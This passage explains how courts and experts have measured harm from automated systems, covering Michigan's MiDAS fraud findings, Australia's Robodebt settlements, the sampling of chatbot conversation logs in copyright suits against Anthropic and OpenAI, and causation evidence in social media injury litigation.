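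Justice Kavanaugh dissented from the dismissal. He would have ruled that federal courts may not certify a damages class that includes unharmed members, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Dismisses Cert Petition On Uninjured Class Members As Improvidently Granted* (2025). That rule would stop unharmed people from inflating the sum a company faces when it decides whether to settle. But it could also require a judge to work out who was harmed before the trial on that question. The patients' lawyer pointed to another drawback, according to the National Law Review. If a company defeats a class action now, the result protects it from further suits by the class members. Under a stricter rule, a member could sue again in state court and argue that the first case never covered her because she had no standing in it.

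*The Supreme Court's dismissal of Labcorp v. Davis* (Daily Journal, 2025) notes that the more permissive approach still applies in the western states for now. It did not help the Arizona drivers in *Ambrosio*, because the court treated underpayment as part of what each driver had to prove to win, and no shared evidence could prove it. A class with many unharmed members is easier to defend if a simple test can remove them later, such as checking TransUnion's record of the reports it sent. The drivers could offer only a separate valuation of each car.

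The antitrust lawsuits over RealPage's rent-setting software raise a similar problem. Renters began suing in 2022, alleging that competing landlords gave the company private data and used its recommendations to push up rents together. An expert could compare rents at buildings that used the software with rents at similar buildings that did not, much as the tuna buyers' expert estimated an overcharge. But landlords could reject a recommendation, as recruiters can with Workday's ratings, so an average increase of 3% might combine buildings where rents rose by 6% with others where they did not rise. The renters do have an advantage over the car owners, because if the software raised rents across a city, even a tenant whose landlord ignored it may have paid more. The cheaper apartments she could have moved to would also have become more expensive.

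## Public benefit systems: Michigan's fraud software and Australia's Robodebt

State Farm's customers lost their class action partly because a court would have had to value 90,000 cars one by one. Michigan's unemployment agency did reopen tens of thousands of its software's decisions and reversed most of them. Australia's Robodebt welfare system used an unlawful method to make its decisions, so nobody had to count the wrong ones. Both governments eventually paid compensation.

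### From a mismatch to a fraud charge

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in 2013. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the state hoped to make the agency more efficient, reduce fraud and raise revenue. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that MiDAS flagged suspicious claims, then automatically charged people with misrepresentation and demanded repayment. A woman who had lost her job at a cleaning company got a bill for more than $13,000 in benefits and fines, although she had been eligible. State law set penalties of 400%, so a person accused of wrongly taking $1,000 could owe $5,000.

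A mismatch between two records is weak evidence of fraud. Suppose an employer reports paying a cleaner $7,000 between January and March, and she claims benefits for the last six weeks of that period. A program that treats her as employed throughout will flag a conflict, even if she lost her job in mid-February and both records are correct. Even a real discrepancy may be an honest mistake rather than the deliberate lie that fraud requires.

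MiDAS often lacked the information to tell these cases apart. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press show a major fault in importing data, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The system ran for nearly two years without active human oversight. In 2015 the state began requiring employees to review and issue fraud findings, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

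### Going back over the files

After federal officials raised concerns, the agency and the US Department of Labor re-examined 22,427 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of them, or 93%, turned out not to be fraud.

This review is stronger evidence than the 90% reversal rate alleged against UnitedHealth, because it did not depend on who chose to appeal. It covered every finding in the group, so the figure has no margin of error for that group. The agency also had little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes. Most importantly, the review identified which findings were wrong, which a random sample could not have done.

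The review did not cover claims that MiDAS had let through, so it could not show how much fraud the software missed. Clearing someone of fraud also doesn't prove they were entitled to every payment, since people can be overpaid by mistake.

It also left out most of the cases. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 in total, and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that Congressman Sander Levin wanted the state to review all of them. The first 22,427 were cases that the computer had decided alone, according to a second report in the AI Incident Database, so they were not a random sample, and their 93% error rate may not hold for the whole group. If it did, there would have been about 50,000 false findings.

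The agency then reviewed about 28,000 more cases. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, by May 2017, the agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year and confirmed 52.5%. If that rate held for all 28,000, the agency identified about 34,000 false fraud findings across the two reviews, or 68% of the cases covered. The Ford School puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. The lower error rate in the second group is consistent with staff having caught some of the computer's mistakes, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

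The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished reviewing fraud determination cases in August 2017 and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

### The Bauserman settlement

Some of the accused had already filed a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in 2015. They alleged that the state had used MiDAS to falsely accuse thousands of people and had denied them due process. The agency's reviews supported the first allegation, but the plaintiffs still had to show that they could claim money from the state. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that they could, according to the business group SBAM. The legislature set aside $20 million that September, and the parties announced a settlement in October.

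People who believed Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had wrongly accused them had to apply for an award. The agency's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023) describes a registration form, due April 5, 2023, that determined who was eligible. Claim forms were due nine days later. The Ford School reports that the state would refund more than 100% of what the agency had falsely claimed from the plaintiffs. This ties compensation to each person's own record, unlike the averages used in the Marcos case.

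A judge gave the settlement final approval on January 29, 2024. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) quotes him as calling it a "100 percent settlement or better" for everyone the lawyers could properly represent within limits set by the Michigan Supreme Court. One woman objected because her claim had been denied. The plaintiffs' law firm, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, says in *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* that more than 3,000 people could share the money, an average of no more than about $6,700 each before any legal fees. These people are fewer than one in ten of the 40,000 whom the Ford School counts as wrongly accused, though the agency had already promised refunds to people whose findings it reversed.

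### How income averaging created debts

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and was meant to recover welfare overpayments. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. As Justice Murphy (2021) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights under review, and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

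Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, or $2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefits for 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. The system spreads her earnings over the whole year:

26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit is $600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. She was entitled to the full $600. With an assumed income of $1,000, her benefit would fall by $400, so the system calculates an overpayment of

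13 × 400 = $5,200

She owes nothing. Averaging would give the right answer only if she had earned about the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who later studied the system for a public inquiry, says in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that this is unlikely for many people without standard full-time jobs. The assumption is particularly bad for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

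The system first sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update her income. If she did not explain the difference, it treated the average as her real income and issued a debt. Many people struggled to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier. In total, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. (The other Robodebt figures are in Australian dollars too.)

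### Why nobody had to count the mistakes

Deanna Amato learned of her debt when the government took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. As Carney (2019) recounts, the government said she owed $2,754 in student benefits from 2012, and it had sent its letters to an old address. After she went to court, it recalculated the debt as $1.48, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

One case with such a large error cannot show how often Robodebt was wrong, but Amato did not have to prove an error rate. On November 25, 2019, the government conceded that it had acted unlawfully in raising her debt from averaged tax data, adding a 10% penalty and seizing her refund. It also agreed to pay her $92 in interest, according to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her. The court's reason was that there was "no probative material" to show that the average matched her actual income.

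That reason applied to everyone whose debt rested on averaging alone. Even if averaging had produced the right figure for 95% of people, the government would still have needed evidence of what each person earned each fortnight before it demanded money. When a method is unlawful, a court needs to know only whether the government used it on a particular person, which government records can show. In Michigan, by contrast, an error rate of 93% did not by itself entitle anyone to compensation.

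This route depends on a law that governs the method. Australian law required calculations based on fortnightly income, but most of the car owners had no similar rule to rely on.

The government answered the illegality argument in *Prygodicz*, a class action that began in November 2019. It argued that it could keep money from people who had actually been overpaid, even if it had calculated their debts unlawfully. This resembles State Farm's argument that a customer who got fair value has no claim. If a court had accepted the government's argument, somebody might have had to reconstruct the fortnightly income of up to 381,000 people.

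Murphy thought the argument was unlikely to succeed. The government had not gathered evidence of what class members other than the named plaintiffs really owed, and it could still pursue any genuine debt through the proper procedure. This reasoning is persuasive, because a government that takes money by force of law should have to prove that the money is owed. But Murphy was only judging whether a settlement was fair, so no court ruled on the argument.

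Individual challenges had not stopped Robodebt. By May 2017, a tribunal that reviews government decisions had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government did not appeal those rulings to a court or change its method. The class action and Amato's test case put far more pressure on the government, and in May 2020 it promised to refund everything it had collected on averaged debts.

### How the first settlement divided the money

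With the refunds under way, the dispute was mainly about interest. The parties settled on the first day of trial, in November 2020, for $112 million including legal costs. A court-appointed lawyer representing the class members estimated that their interest claims were worth between $39 million and $194 million. Murphy approved the deal in June 2021 and declared that debts based on averaged tax data were invalid unless there was other evidence of a steady income.

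Averaging was illegal, but that left open who should be paid. Some of the roughly 648,000 class members had received letters but never had an averaged debt. The table shows how the 2021 settlement and a later one treated each group. "Fixed" means a standard payment that people can choose instead of an individual assessment.

| Group | 2021 settlement | 2026 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Averaged debt, paid nothing (about 52,000) | Debt cancelled, no payment | $1,000 fixed, with proof of harm |
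| 2. Averaged debt, paid some or all (about 381,000) | Refund and a share | $1,750 fixed |
| 3(a). Recalculated debt below what they had paid (about 13,000) | A share | $1,750 fixed |
| 3(b). Recalculated debt equal to or above what they had paid | Nothing | $1,000 fixed, with proof of harm |
| 4. Debt never based on averaging | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5. Bereaved people with a psychiatric illness | Not included | Individual assessment only |

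For people in group 3, the government had replaced an averaged debt with one based on evidence such as payslips. Suppose it first demanded $3,000 from a man, who paid $2,000. If his payslips showed that he owed $1,500, he had paid $500 too much and received a share in 2021. If they showed that he owed $2,500, he received nothing.

Groups 3(b) and 4 together had about 202,000 people. Their lawyers argued that the government had obtained their payslips by threatening them with unlawful debts, and that this tainted the later, accurate debts. Murphy thought this argument was weak.

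Each eligible person's share depended on how much the government had taken and how long it had kept the money, using simple interest:

interest = amount taken × annual rate × years held

At the same rate, someone who lost $2,000 for three years would get four times as much as someone who lost $1,000 for 18 months. After the $8.4 million in legal costs the court had approved by then, the average was about $260.

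The government did the sorting itself, and the accounting firm KPMG checked random samples of the classifications and payments. Sampling is less controversial here than in the Marcos case because it was used only to find mistakes in the process, and nobody's payment depended on a sample average.

### What the Royal Commission changed

In August 2022 the government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry, into Robodebt. In its 2023 report, the Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Attorney-General's Department's *Questions without notice*. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned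 or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017, when its problems became apparent.

The documents mattered because Murphy had seen little evidence in 2021 that officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful. He suspected a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Commission's evidence supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to both. That state of mind would have been hard to prove from statistics alone, but legal advice can show what officials had been told.

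Two class members applied in September 2024 to appeal against the first settlement, and the parties agreed on a new one a year later. Justice Beach approved it on June 23, 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The government will pay up to $548.5 million on top of the original $112 million. The additional money covers $475 million in compensation, up to $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million to run the settlement scheme. The government did not admit liability. Justice Beach did not have to decide the misfeasance claim, but he thought the case for it was stronger from 2017 onwards.

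### A fixed sum or an individual assessment

The new settlement lets most eligible people choose how to claim. People in groups 2 and 3(a) can take the $1,750 without further proof, because losing money to an unlawful debt very probably caused them some stress and inconvenience. People in groups 1 and 3(b) must first show that the debt caused them some financial or other harm.

Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), claimants must prove their claims on the ordinary "more likely than not" standard. A claimant with a psychiatric illness must show that the debt "materially contributed" to it and provide supporting material from a doctor. Payments are capped at $50,000 for such illnesses and $20,000 for distress linked to a financial loss.

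This choice answers much of the objection to paying by formula. Someone with a serious injury doesn't have to accept a standard sum, and someone with a small loss can avoid reliving the experience for an assessor. It does not help people who lost their records or never saw a doctor, as one class member objected. Beach expected the administrators to be sensible about missing documents.

About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). If all of them took $1,750, the cost would be about $219 million, about half of the $440 million left after the deductions Beach approved. If individual claims exceed the money remaining after the fixed payments, the administrators will reduce them all by the same proportion, but Beach expected them to be paid almost in full. Any money left over goes back to the government.

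Unlike the first settlement, the second required people to register, and only about a third of those entitled to do so had registered. Beach acknowledged that many in the class probably struggle with bureaucracy, so those who miss out may include some of the people Robodebt hurt most.

The largest deduction is for Omni Bridgeway, which helped finance the appeal in return for part of the proceeds. It asked for $71.25 million, and Beach allowed $35 million. In August 2026 it went to an appeals court over the payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). Services Australia expects the fixed payments to go out by March 2027 and the individually assessed ones to begin in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*, updated October 2026).

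## Sampling what a chatbot says: the fights over conversation logs

Robodebt put everyone's income through the same formula, so a court could judge the method by reading it. Nobody can work out from a chatbot's code what it has told its users. A chatbot's output is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. The answer also depends on how the user phrases the question, what she said earlier and which version of the model she is using. To find out how often a chatbot says something harmful, an expert has to collect its answers and count the harmful ones.

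Asking a chatbot a question only a few times can give a misleading picture of how it answers. Suppose it gives a forbidden answer to a certain question one time in 50. A tester who asks once has a 98% chance of missing that answer, while one who asks 200 times has a 98% chance of seeing it at least once. Both could report honestly to a court and seem to contradict each other.

Two sets of copyright lawsuits have produced detailed arguments about how to count the times a chatbot repeats copyrighted work. Music publishers are suing Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, and the New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The publishers say the companies copied their work to train AI models and that the chatbots sometimes repeat it to users.

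### How large a sample a rare answer needs

If a harmful answer occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains none is

(1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

So the sample will miss the problem about 90% of the time. A sample of 5 million would contain about 500 cases. For rare events, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

relative margin = 1.96 / √(number of cases found)

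With 500 cases, this margin is about 9% of the estimate itself, or 44 cases either way. The margin of 5 percentage points from 385 loan files would be useless here because it is 500 times the rate the expert wants to measure.

If the expert finds no cases at all, this formula doesn't work. She can instead ask how high the true rate, *p*, could be and still leave a 5% chance of finding nothing in *n* conversations:

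(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Finding nothing in 1,000 conversations therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. In this example the true rate is 0.01%, but a chatbot with a rate 20 times as high could also have passed the test.

### Five million exchanges with Claude

Concord Music Group and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 over song lyrics. In March 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen (2025) ordered the company to produce a "statistically significant sample" of users' prompts and Claude's outputs from a six-month period. She also barred Anthropic from later arguing that the sample was unrepresentative.

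The two sides agreed to assume that 0.006% of the records were relevant, but not on how precise the sample should be. In their *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers asked for a relative margin of 5% and Anthropic for 25%. Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, gave the formula for the sample size, where *E* is the relative margin:

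n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × E²)

| Proposal | Records | Expected relevant records | Relative margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 million | 60 | 25% |
| Court | 5 million | 300 | 11.3% |
| Publishers | 24.5 million | 1,470 | 5% |

Cutting the margin of error to a fifth takes about 25 times as many records. The publishers said they needed the larger sample to catch even rarer events, such as an Anthropic founder using Claude to look for their lyrics. This was a weak argument, because a targeted search would be much more useful than random sampling for finding a single incident. If there were 500 million records, a sample of 24.5 million would have only about a 5% chance of including any particular one.

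Anthropic had a better objection to the publishers' plan to take records from a fixed set of days around when the suit was filed. Chen, a data scientist at the company, pointed out that people use Claude differently on weekdays and weekends, that the number of users was growing quickly, and that the publishers' investigators may have been testing Claude at that time.

*Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, set the sample at 5 million prompt-output pairs. Half would be drawn at random from the 27 days up to the filing of the suit, and half at random from the five months after it. Judge van Keulen noted that the experts on both sides accepted margins of error between 10% and 25% as valid.

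This design allows a comparison of Claude before and after the lawsuit, but to estimate the overall rate, an expert has to weight each half of the sample by its share of all exchanges. Suppose users asked for lyrics in 0.01% of exchanges before the suit and 0.004% afterwards, and 90% of all exchanges took place after the suit. The overall rate is then 0.0046%, whereas a plain average of the two halves would give 0.007%. An expert would also have to count infringing answers separately from requests for lyrics, since Claude may refuse a request.

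Chen's declaration became notorious because it supported the 25% margin by citing an article whose title did not exist and whose authors had never worked together. Latham & Watkins (2025), Anthropic's law firm, explained that it had found a real article and asked Claude to format the citation. Claude kept the correct link but gave the wrong title and authors, and the lawyers' manual check missed the error. Van Keulen called it "a plain and simple AI hallucination", struck out the paragraph and said the mistake damaged the credibility of the whole declaration. The formula still gives the right sample sizes, but choosing a margin is a matter of judgment, so the expert's credibility matters for that choice.

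By late August 2026, Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed in support of the company.

### How the news publishers got 20 million conversations

In May 2024 the news publishers asked OpenAI for ChatGPT conversations related to their articles. OpenAI replied that it compresses old conversations and would have to unpack billions of them to search for a newspaper's name, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. According to OpenAI (2025), the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted the company's offer of 20 million. In August 2025 they picked nearly 20 million from a list of metadata, which included details such as dates but not the text of the conversations. The publishers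 could therefore hardly have favored conversations that quoted their articles.

OpenAI was still deleting conversations. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered it to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion.

A new dispute began when the publishers demanded the entire sample of 20 million conversations. They had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200. OpenAI wanted to use search terms to find these and keep the rest private. This would have protected nearly all the users, but a search for "New York Times" would miss a reply that repeated an article without naming the newspaper.

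The usual safeguard is to read a random sample of the discarded conversations, but this works badly for rare events. If a reviewer read 100,000 of them and found nothing relevant, there could still be up to about 600 relevant conversations among the 20 million, by the 3/*n* rule. A neutral expert could instead have compared the full sample with the publishers' articles and disclosed only the matches.

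On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversation logs. To protect users, she relied on a court order limiting what the lawyers could do with the logs and on OpenAI's removal of identifying details. She also noted that Anthropic had been told to produce its whole sample.

Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked the users or even notified them. OpenAI argued that removing names does not guarantee anonymity, because people describe their own lives in detail. It cited AOL's 2006 release of searches by 650,000 unnamed users, from which two *New York Times* reporters identified a woman. The risk is real, though disclosure to lawyers under a court order exposes people far less than a public release does.

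In January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. He said Wang "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court stopped the wholesale disclosure of wiretapped phone calls. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

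OpenAI had delivered the sample in December 2025, but with more than 19 billion redactions. Wang said the company had added so many that the data was "unusable". The publishers received a cleaner version on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. They say it still hides some of their names and web addresses, which they need for their searches. Software that removes names to protect users can also remove the evidence that a reply came from a particular newspaper.

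In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs matter because a rate measured with the filter on is weak evidence of how the model behaved without it.

### What 24 matches in 20 million show

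OpenAI made the sample a central part of its defense. Its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed that September, says its expert found only 24 cases in which ChatGPT repeated the publishers' articles word for word, a rate of 0.00012%, or about one in 830,000 conversations. The company reports similarly low rates from the publishers' own experts, including 0.00011% for the *Times* and the *Daily News* group. For authors suing over their books, OpenAI puts the rate at no more than 0.00007%, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

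With only 24 cases, the relative margin of error is about 40%, so the plausible range is roughly 14 to 34 cases per 20 million. The sample of 120 million that the publishers wanted would have contained about 144 cases and cut the margin to about 16%. The added precision would hardly change the argument, since the rate is tiny at either end of the range.

Even a tiny rate can produce many copies. At the same rate, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 copied passages, with a range of roughly 7,000 to 17,000. OpenAI uses the percentage to argue that training was "fair use", an exception to copyright that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. The percentage is useful for that argument because it suggests that few people use ChatGPT to read old articles. It doesn't support the claim that ChatGPT never copies, which the 24 cases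 of copying disprove.

The count also depends on what the expert treats as copying. A search for identical wording will miss close paraphrases, and requiring fewer shared words will find more matches. Microsoft, a defendant in the same litigation, turned over 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot assistant. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, reports that 59,545 of them, or 0.7%, shared at least 16 words with news content that Copilot had drawn on. Some of those matches may be headlines or short quotations.

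That 0.7% can't be compared with OpenAI's rate, because the Copilot conversations were not a random sample. The parties chose them because they mentioned the publishers' websites. Microsoft argues that this makes its low numbers more impressive, since such conversations should contain more copying than usual. That argument is reasonable for news articles but less convincing for the 24 replies that matched at least 30 words of a book, because a conversation that mentions a newspaper's website is not obviously more likely to quote a book.

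The publishers also dispute the ChatGPT sample itself. In a July 2026 motion, they ask Wang to punish OpenAI for destroying evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had selected, over a million because it had deleted the originals and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". As a result, they say, the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up articles on the web while answering.

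Replacements on this scale are a serious flaw, but they probably would not change the overall result. Suppose the missing 2 million conversations had contained copying ten times as often as the other 18 million. The original sample would then have had about 46 matches, a rate of 0.00023%, instead of 24. Earlier deletions could have biased the evidence more. The publishers say OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after they sued, including ones that users had chosen to delete or not to save. Those users may use ChatGPT differently from others, but nobody can check that now.

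The publishers want Wang to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample, a remedy that would fit the misconduct they allege. They also want her to find that ChatGPT copies their work in a "substantial and systematic" way. That finding would be harder to justify if OpenAI has correctly reported the rates from the publishers' own experts, unless the deleted conversations were very different from the surviving ones.

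OpenAI cited the 24 matches again on October 23, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers' motion concerns only the use of their articles in training, and how often the chatbot's replies copy those articles is at most indirect evidence on that question. A ruling was still pending in early November. In *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, Rijo (2026) counts 10.8 million works at stake.

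### Prompts written for a lawsuit

Plaintiffs can also test whether a chatbot will repeat a protected work by writing their own prompts, which doesn't require the company's logs. A single success can prove that the model is able to repeat the work, but the number of successes means little unless the court knows how many attempts the plaintiffs made.

The music publishers gave Anthropic only the exchanges between their investigators and Claude that they were relying on, nearly 5,000 in all. Anthropic asked for the rest, arguing that the successful attempts would be much weaker evidence if they had required hundreds of failed ones. In her May 2025 order, van Keulen refused because prompts that lawyers write for a case reveal their thinking and are legally protected, but she left room for narrower requests. The refusal was fair as long as the publishers offered the exchanges only as examples.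 If they had used them to show how easily Claude produces lyrics, Anthropic would have had a much stronger claim to see the failures.

OpenAI's expert ran a more systematic test. He chose 710 of the news publishers' works at random, submitted prompts about them and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. By the 3/*n* rule, the copying rate for prompts of this kind is probably below 0.0044%. That limit is about 37 times the rate OpenAI found in real conversations, so the test was too small to detect copying that rare.

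Even this bound is too generous to OpenAI, because the outputs were not independent. A model is more likely to repeat a text that appeared many times in its training data, so testing 100 prompts about one obscure article provides much less information than testing one prompt about each of 100 articles. If the expert counts works instead of outputs, finding none repeated among 710 means the model could still repeat up to about 0.4% of works in response to such prompts, or about 45,000 of the 10.8 million works.

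Both sides also tried to make ChatGPT's models produce copied text. OpenAI's expert sent more than 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 works and recovered 2.3% of their text on average. The publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts, some on models and settings that ordinary users can't access. By OpenAI's account, they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works they tested, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each of those works. These tests show what a determined person could extract, but not how often ordinary users receive copied text, because they rely on prompts that ordinary users may never write.

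Prompts written by an expert are most useful for comparisons. The expert could send the same 10,000 prompts to a model with and without its filter, repeating each one to allow for randomness. If the model copied text 300 times without the filter and 15 times with it, the filter would be the likely reason. Logs alone can't show the filter's effect as clearly, because users change what they ask over time.

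### Counting what a chatbot posts in public

Some chatbots publish their output on social media, where outsiders can sample it without a court order. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published an estimate of how many sexualized images Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had made. A sample of public posts can give a court a good estimate of how often a chatbot published such images if it is drawn at random from a complete list of the posts.

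Suppose a chatbot posts 1 million images in a week, and researchers examine 10,000 of them at random. If 800 are sexualized, they would estimate 80,000 sexualized images for the week, give or take about 5,000. The sample doesn't cover images made in private conversations. It also misses posts that users or the company deleted before the researchers collected them, which may well include the worst ones.

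Researchers often use software to sort so many images, and its mistakes matter most for rare categories. Suppose 5 of the 10,000 images show children in a sexualized way, and the software catches all 5 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 105 images, only 5 of them correctly. Scaling up from the flagged images would give an estimate of 10,500 such images in the week instead of 500. People therefore have to check the flagged images before anyone extrapolates. Even then, five cases are too few for a precise estimate, because the relative margin of error is almost 90%.

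A sexualized picture of an adult might show an invented person, someone who agreed to it, or someone who had no idea it existed, and the image alone doesn't reveal which. If the legal claim depends on consent, researchers can count the pictures but would need other evidence to count the victims.

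## Psychological injury from social media and chatbots: causation, test trials and settlement

People who sue over an eating disorder, a delusion or a relative's suicide must prove that the product caused it. Even an exact count of a chatbot's harmful replies would not show that any of them caused an injury. Courts require proof of both general causation, meaning that the product can cause this type of injury, and specific causation, meaning that it caused this person's injury. Families suing social media companies have spent years arguing over both, and people who sue chatbot makers will face many of the same arguments.

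### How a group's risk bears on one person

Suppose 100 of every 10,000 teenagers who don't use a certain app develop an eating disorder, compared with 120 of every 10,000 similar teenagers who do. Dividing the users' risk by the non-users' risk gives the relative risk (RR), here 1.2. About 100 of the users would have become ill anyway, so the app accounts for 20 of the 120 cases, or 17%. The general formula is

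attributable share = (RR − 1) / RR

An RR of 1.5 gives a 33% probability that the app caused a user's illness, an RR of 2 gives 50% and an RR of 3 gives 67%. A plaintiff whose only evidence is the comparison between groups must therefore show that the app more than doubled the risk to prove that it more likely than not caused her illness. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit rejected claims that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, partly because the plaintiffs' experts could not show a doubled risk. The Texas Supreme Court took a similar approach two years later. Other courts accept a smaller increase if evidence about the individual rules out other likely causes.

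The formula assumes that the app caused the extra cases, rather than some other difference between the groups. In this example, teenagers from difficult homes are more likely to be depressed and also spend more time on the app.

| | Heavy users | Heavy users with depression | Light users | Light users with depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult home | 600 | 180 (30%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |
| Stable home | 400 | 24 (6%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |
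| All | 1,000 | 204 (20.4%) | 1,000 | 90 (9%) |

An expert who used only the bottom row would report an RR of about 2.3 and an attributable share of 56%, which is enough to win, but within each kind of home the RR is 1.2 and the share is 17%. Depression can also lead teenagers to spend more time online, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate that effect from the reverse.

The formula can also give too low a figure. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the 1980s that it misses people who would have become ill anyway but did so sooner because of an exposure. If an app brings on depression at 15 in fifty teenagers who would otherwise have developed it at 17, a study that counts cases at 18 will find no increase. The formula then gives an attributable share of zero, even though the app made all fifty teenagers ill two years earlier.

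A product that helps some people and harms others creates a similar problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 teenagers would have become ill without an app, and the app prevents 30 of those cases but causes 50 new ones. Of the 120 teenagers who become ill, the formula gives the share harmed by the app as 17%, but the true share is 50 of 120, or 42%. This could easily apply to chatbots, which may talk some users out of suicide and encourage others to attempt it. These are good reasons not to treat a doubled risk as a fixed requirement, but a plaintiff still needs some evidence that she is one of the people the product harmed.

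### What experts can tell a jury

Most of the social media suits are in two proceedings. Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees one in California state court in Los Angeles, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees the other, a federal multidistrict litigation. Each has combined more than 3,000 cases, according to *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026). The main defendants are Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), Google (which owns YouTube), TikTok and Snap.

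In September 2025 Kuhl ruled on the companies' attempt to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' general causation experts. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025) explains that a judge in this role excludes only opinions that lack a reasonable basis and does not choose between competing experts.

Kuhl compared two earlier California appeals. In one, an expert blamed diesel exhaust for a railway worker's lymphoma, although no study had reported that link. He estimated that the worker's exposure would cause 2,864 to 3,875 extra cancers per million people. The appeals court held that the trial judge should not have excluded him, because inferring a cause from an association requires expert judgment, and the first victims of a new hazard should not be barred from court because research is unfinished. Extra cancers in less than 0.4% of people would not come close to doubling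 anyone's overall cancer risk, so the ruling is hard to reconcile with a strict doubled-risk rule. But federal law makes causation easier to prove for injured railway workers than for most plaintiffs.

The other expert blamed a diabetes drug for heart failure on the strength of a single trial. Its researchers had warned that the finding might be a false positive because they had tested for several effects. If a drug has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one will still look significant at the 5% level is

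1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The expert admitted that chance could explain the result, and he did not consider other human studies that had found no link. The appeals court agreed that a jury should not hear his testimony.

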